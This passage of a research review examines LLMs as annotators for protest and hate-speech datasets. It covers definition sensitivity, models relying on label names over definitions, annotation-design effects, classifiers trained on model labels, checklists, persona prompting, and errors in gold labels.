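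Changing the definition of a protest changed between 39.5% and 47.1% of labels, against floors of 5.6% to 12.0%. Mamaev and colleagues had deliberately included borderline protests, and some of the definitions set exact thresholds. One text described about a dozen people outside a school. All three models counted it as a protest when the minimum was three people, rejected it when the minimum was 50, and gave the size of the crowd as the reason. Definitions of hate speech seldom contain such easily checked criteria. A sample of borderline posts might show a larger effect for hate speech too, but the study did not include one.

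Changing a definition can also change a model's labels even when the model doesn't apply the definition correctly. Two of the definitions of assassination were identical except that one required the victim to die, so every text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. Yet when given the looser definition, a model left out between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts it included under the stricter one.

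### What models have already learned about toxicity

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how far a definition can correct a model's existing concept of toxicity. It used nine models released between 2023 and early 2025: three versions of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small-24B, Mixtral-8x7B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B. The results may not hold for current models. Each model labelled 1,000 posts from each of five datasets, first without a definition, then with the dataset's own definition, and finally with definitions from elsewhere.

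Average accuracy was 80.3% without a definition and 82.0% with the right one. Adding the definition changed 11.3% of labels, which implies that it corrected six or seven labels per 100 posts and made four or five correct ones wrong.

Borrowed definitions led models to flag too few posts when they were narrow and required an attack on a group, and too many when they were broad. The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, so a dataset maker who used the wrong one would not notice from the confidence scores.

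In Casanova and colleagues' tests, the choice of definition affected accuracy about as much as the choice of model on average, and much more on some datasets. They report that the definition moved accuracy by 17 percentage points and the model by only 5, and conclude that careful definitions matter more than larger models. However, the 17 points match the gap on a single dataset, of comments on Fox News stories, where accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4%, while the 5 points are an average. The published averages for the different definitions range from 76.4% to 82.6%, a gap of about 6 points.

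The researchers also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and used software to measure how closely the explanation resembled each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. This is an easy way to compare models before using them, though the similarity accounts for only about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy.

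When given definitions and examples, models corrected only 34.8% of the labels they had got wrong without them, and 20.8% of the wrong labels they had given with more than 90% confidence. Casanova and colleagues call this "decision stickiness". But they counted every departure from the gold label as an error, and a model should keep its answer if the gold label is wrong.

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four older models the definitions of HateXplain's three labels, either correctly matched or swapped, so that "normal" might be given the definition of hate speech. They scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4 scored 0.42 with the correct definitions and averaged 0.27 over the five wrong arrangements. Phi-3's score fell from 0.20 to 0.06, Llama 3's fell from 0.21 to 0.17, and Mistral-7B scored 0.05 either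 way.

Mohammadi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models generally give priority to the definition in the prompt. GPT-4's score suggests the opposite. Suppose a perfect model followed every swapped definition faithfully, on a test with equal numbers of each label. Three of the five wrong arrangements leave one label in place and would score 0, and the other two leave none in place and would score −0.5:

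(3 × 0 + 2 × −0.5) / 5 = −0.2

GPT-4 stayed well above zero, so it must have relied largely on the names of the labels. A dataset maker whose definition of "hate speech" differs from ordinary usage might do better with a neutral name, such as "category A". The researchers also left out definitions that are valid but disputed, as definitions of toxic speech usually are.

A single clause in a guideline can help a model classify the posts it describes, but may make the model less accurate on others. Melis and colleagues tested three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL, on constructed sentences. With a definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality or opinions, Mistral's error rate on harmless but misleading sentences was 23.3%, compared with 34.8% without a definition. On hateful sentences with altered spelling, its error rate rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. Llama-3 did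 best overall but still misclassified about 94% of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

### Repeatable labels that change with the task

A model that gives the same answer every time can look more dependable than it is. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from Kern's earlier layout experiment. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, Meta's Llama 4 and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), and Mistral's Large 3 and Medium 3.5.

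The researchers kept the definitions the same but varied three other things. They asked about offensive language and hate speech together (in either order) or separately, presented tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and either asked for a confidence score or didn't. This gave 12 designs, and each model labelled all the tweets three times under each design.

| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
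| Same model, same design, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different design | 0.76 |
| Model against the human majority | 0.54 |

Most of these models were far more consistent than the people in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, whose labels on a different set of posts agreed with their own earlier ones at a kappa of 0.49. But consistent labels can still be wrong. A model that misreads an idiom will probably misread it in every run and in every post that contains it, so three runs of one model are more like one annotator answering three times than like three people's opinions.

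The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. An ordinary margin of error for 3,000 tweets would be about 1.7 percentage points either way, but it rose to 17.7 points when Reiter and colleagues included the variation between designs and models.

Researchers can't correct for the effects of an annotation design with one fixed adjustment, because the effects differ between models. Batching cut costs by about three quarters, but it raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. A trial with people would not have predicted the effects on models either. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by about 6 percentage points but raised the models' rate by about 3.

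A model's confidence scores matched its chance of repeating its own label better than its chance of agreeing with a person. Asking for these scores also raised the share of "offensive" labels by 2.3 percentage points. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs before reporting how common hate speech is.

### Training a classifier on model labels

Hakimi and colleagues tested whether model labels can replace human labels in training. The task was to find hostility towards immigrants without flagging criticism of immigration policy. They asked crowd workers and models whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes.

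The researchers had split the question in two because workers barely agreed in a trial with a single question (kappa 0.175). Splitting it also reduced the share of 25,974 comments that GPT-5.2 flagged, from 30.2% to 21.8%. With the single question, the model seems to have flagged any negative comment that mentioned immigration.

They then trained four small German or multilingual classifiers on either human or model labels and tested them on comments that at least three people had labelled. The table gives the results for two of the classifiers as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

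| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

Of the four classifiers, all but german-bert performed better when trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels than on the human labels. Labels from Qwen3.5-122B, a model anyone can download, gave results close to those from human labels. However, each human training label came from only one worker. Majority votes would have made better training labels, but at three or more times the price.

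Similar scores can result from different mistakes. GPT-5.2 labeled comments about border control as anti-immigrant at a rate 49 percentage points higher than humans did, and Qwen did so at a rate 55 points higher. A platform that relied on these labels could remove criticism of policy.

The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Moderators who review only uncertain decisions would therefore miss more of the errors from classifiers trained on model labels.

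### Checklists

Hakimi's two questions form a short checklist with a fixed rule for combining the answers. The *xList-Hate* system by Girón and colleagues learns the rule from data instead. Some of its ten questions are about what the text does, such as whether it uses a slur or blames a group for social problems. Another is whether the writer endorses the hostile words or only quotes them.

The model answers each question in a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence the next. Each prompt includes a short explanation and a few examples. The prompts tell the model that it is an expert in detecting hate speech, but they never ask whether the text is hate speech. For "the refugees will live off our money", a model would probably answer that the text has a protected target and assigns blame, but contains no slur or call for violence.

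The ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns. A decision tree, which is a series of branches based on those answers, learns from a dataset's human labels which patterns count as hateful. It can also learn the annotators' mistakes. If they often labelled quoted slurs as hateful, the tree may have no branch for quotation. But anyone can read the tree and see that the branch is missing, which is much harder with an ordinary classifier. A platform with its own policy could write the tree by hand.

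The checklist needs ten model calls per post. Some models, especially smaller ones, refused to answer or gave no clear yes or no. In those cases, Girón and colleagues used whichever word, "yes" or "no", the model had given the higher probability, so some of the answers that the checklist's accuracy depends on reflect only a weak preference.

### Models that play an annotator

Researchers have also tried to reproduce differences between annotators by giving a model a persona, such as a nationality or a personality type. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) found that models used only some of the demographic details in a persona. Their labels also tended towards an aggregate view even when the models were prompted for a personal one.

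Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, compared personas with real people. They asked 293 students and university staff to label 20 tweets and give their type on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personalities. On average, people of several "feeling" types labelled more than 60% of the tweets as hate speech, while people of some "thinking" types labelled fewer than half that way. With about 18 people per type, the averages for single types are rough.

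The researchers then gave the same types to four small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. "Thinking" personas made the models more confident that a text was hateful, the reverse of the human pattern. The models also exaggerated some differences. When two personas differed in a single trait, Qwen gave different labels to 63% of the tweets from the Davidson data.

These results concern personality types and small models, so they do not show how a current model would imitate Muslim annotators, for example. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) sets up a comparison in which a Muslim and a Catholic persona label posts about Muslims. A difference between their labels would show that the prompt has an effect, but checking whether the effect is realistic would require labels from actual Muslims. Even then, a single persona couldn't represent the range of views among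 those annotators.

### When a model and a gold label disagree

In the Davidson data, annotators labeled as "hate speech" a tweet that objected to a football team's racist name. A model that applied the written definition would label the tweet differently and be marked wrong. The usual score doesn't show whether a model followed the definition or misunderstood the tweet.

This circularity can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 gold labels break the dataset's own guidelines. Model A applies the guidelines correctly to every post, so it matches 900 gold labels and scores 90%. Model B has learned the annotators' habits and repeats 60 of their 100 mistakes but makes no others, so it scores 96%. Model B ranks higher even though it applies the guidelines less accurately.

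To distinguish model errors from annotator errors, a study could have people who know the guidelines review the disputed posts. The reviewers should work independently, without seeing the model's label or the gold label, and name the clause that decides each case. They should also review some posts on which the two labels agree, because both can be wrong. For some posts, they may find that the guidelines allow either label, in which case neither the model nor the annotators made an error.

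Hakimi and colleagues had a domain expert relabel 120 of their test comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. That makes the test labels fairly trustworthy overall, but the expert did not separately review the comments on which the model and the crowd disagreed. In the wider sample of 5,000 comments, crowd workers confirmed only 61% of those that GPT-5.2 had flagged using the two questions, and nobody knows how often the model was right about the other 39%.

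Reviewing a model's labels shows whether they fit the guidelines, but not whether the model used the guidelines to reach them. To test that, researchers could change one clause and predict which labels should change. In EDOS, they could reverse the rule that casual use of a gendered slur is sexist. A model that follows the guidelines should then change its labels on the 910 comments in that category and keep them on the other 3,944 sexist comments, apart from the few changes that any rewording causes. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on new posts, since the model may have seen the published ones in training.

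Neither test works for a descriptive dataset, because its annotators had no common rule to break. If a model's labels differ from theirs, it has failed to predict their opinions, even if it can justify its own labels well.
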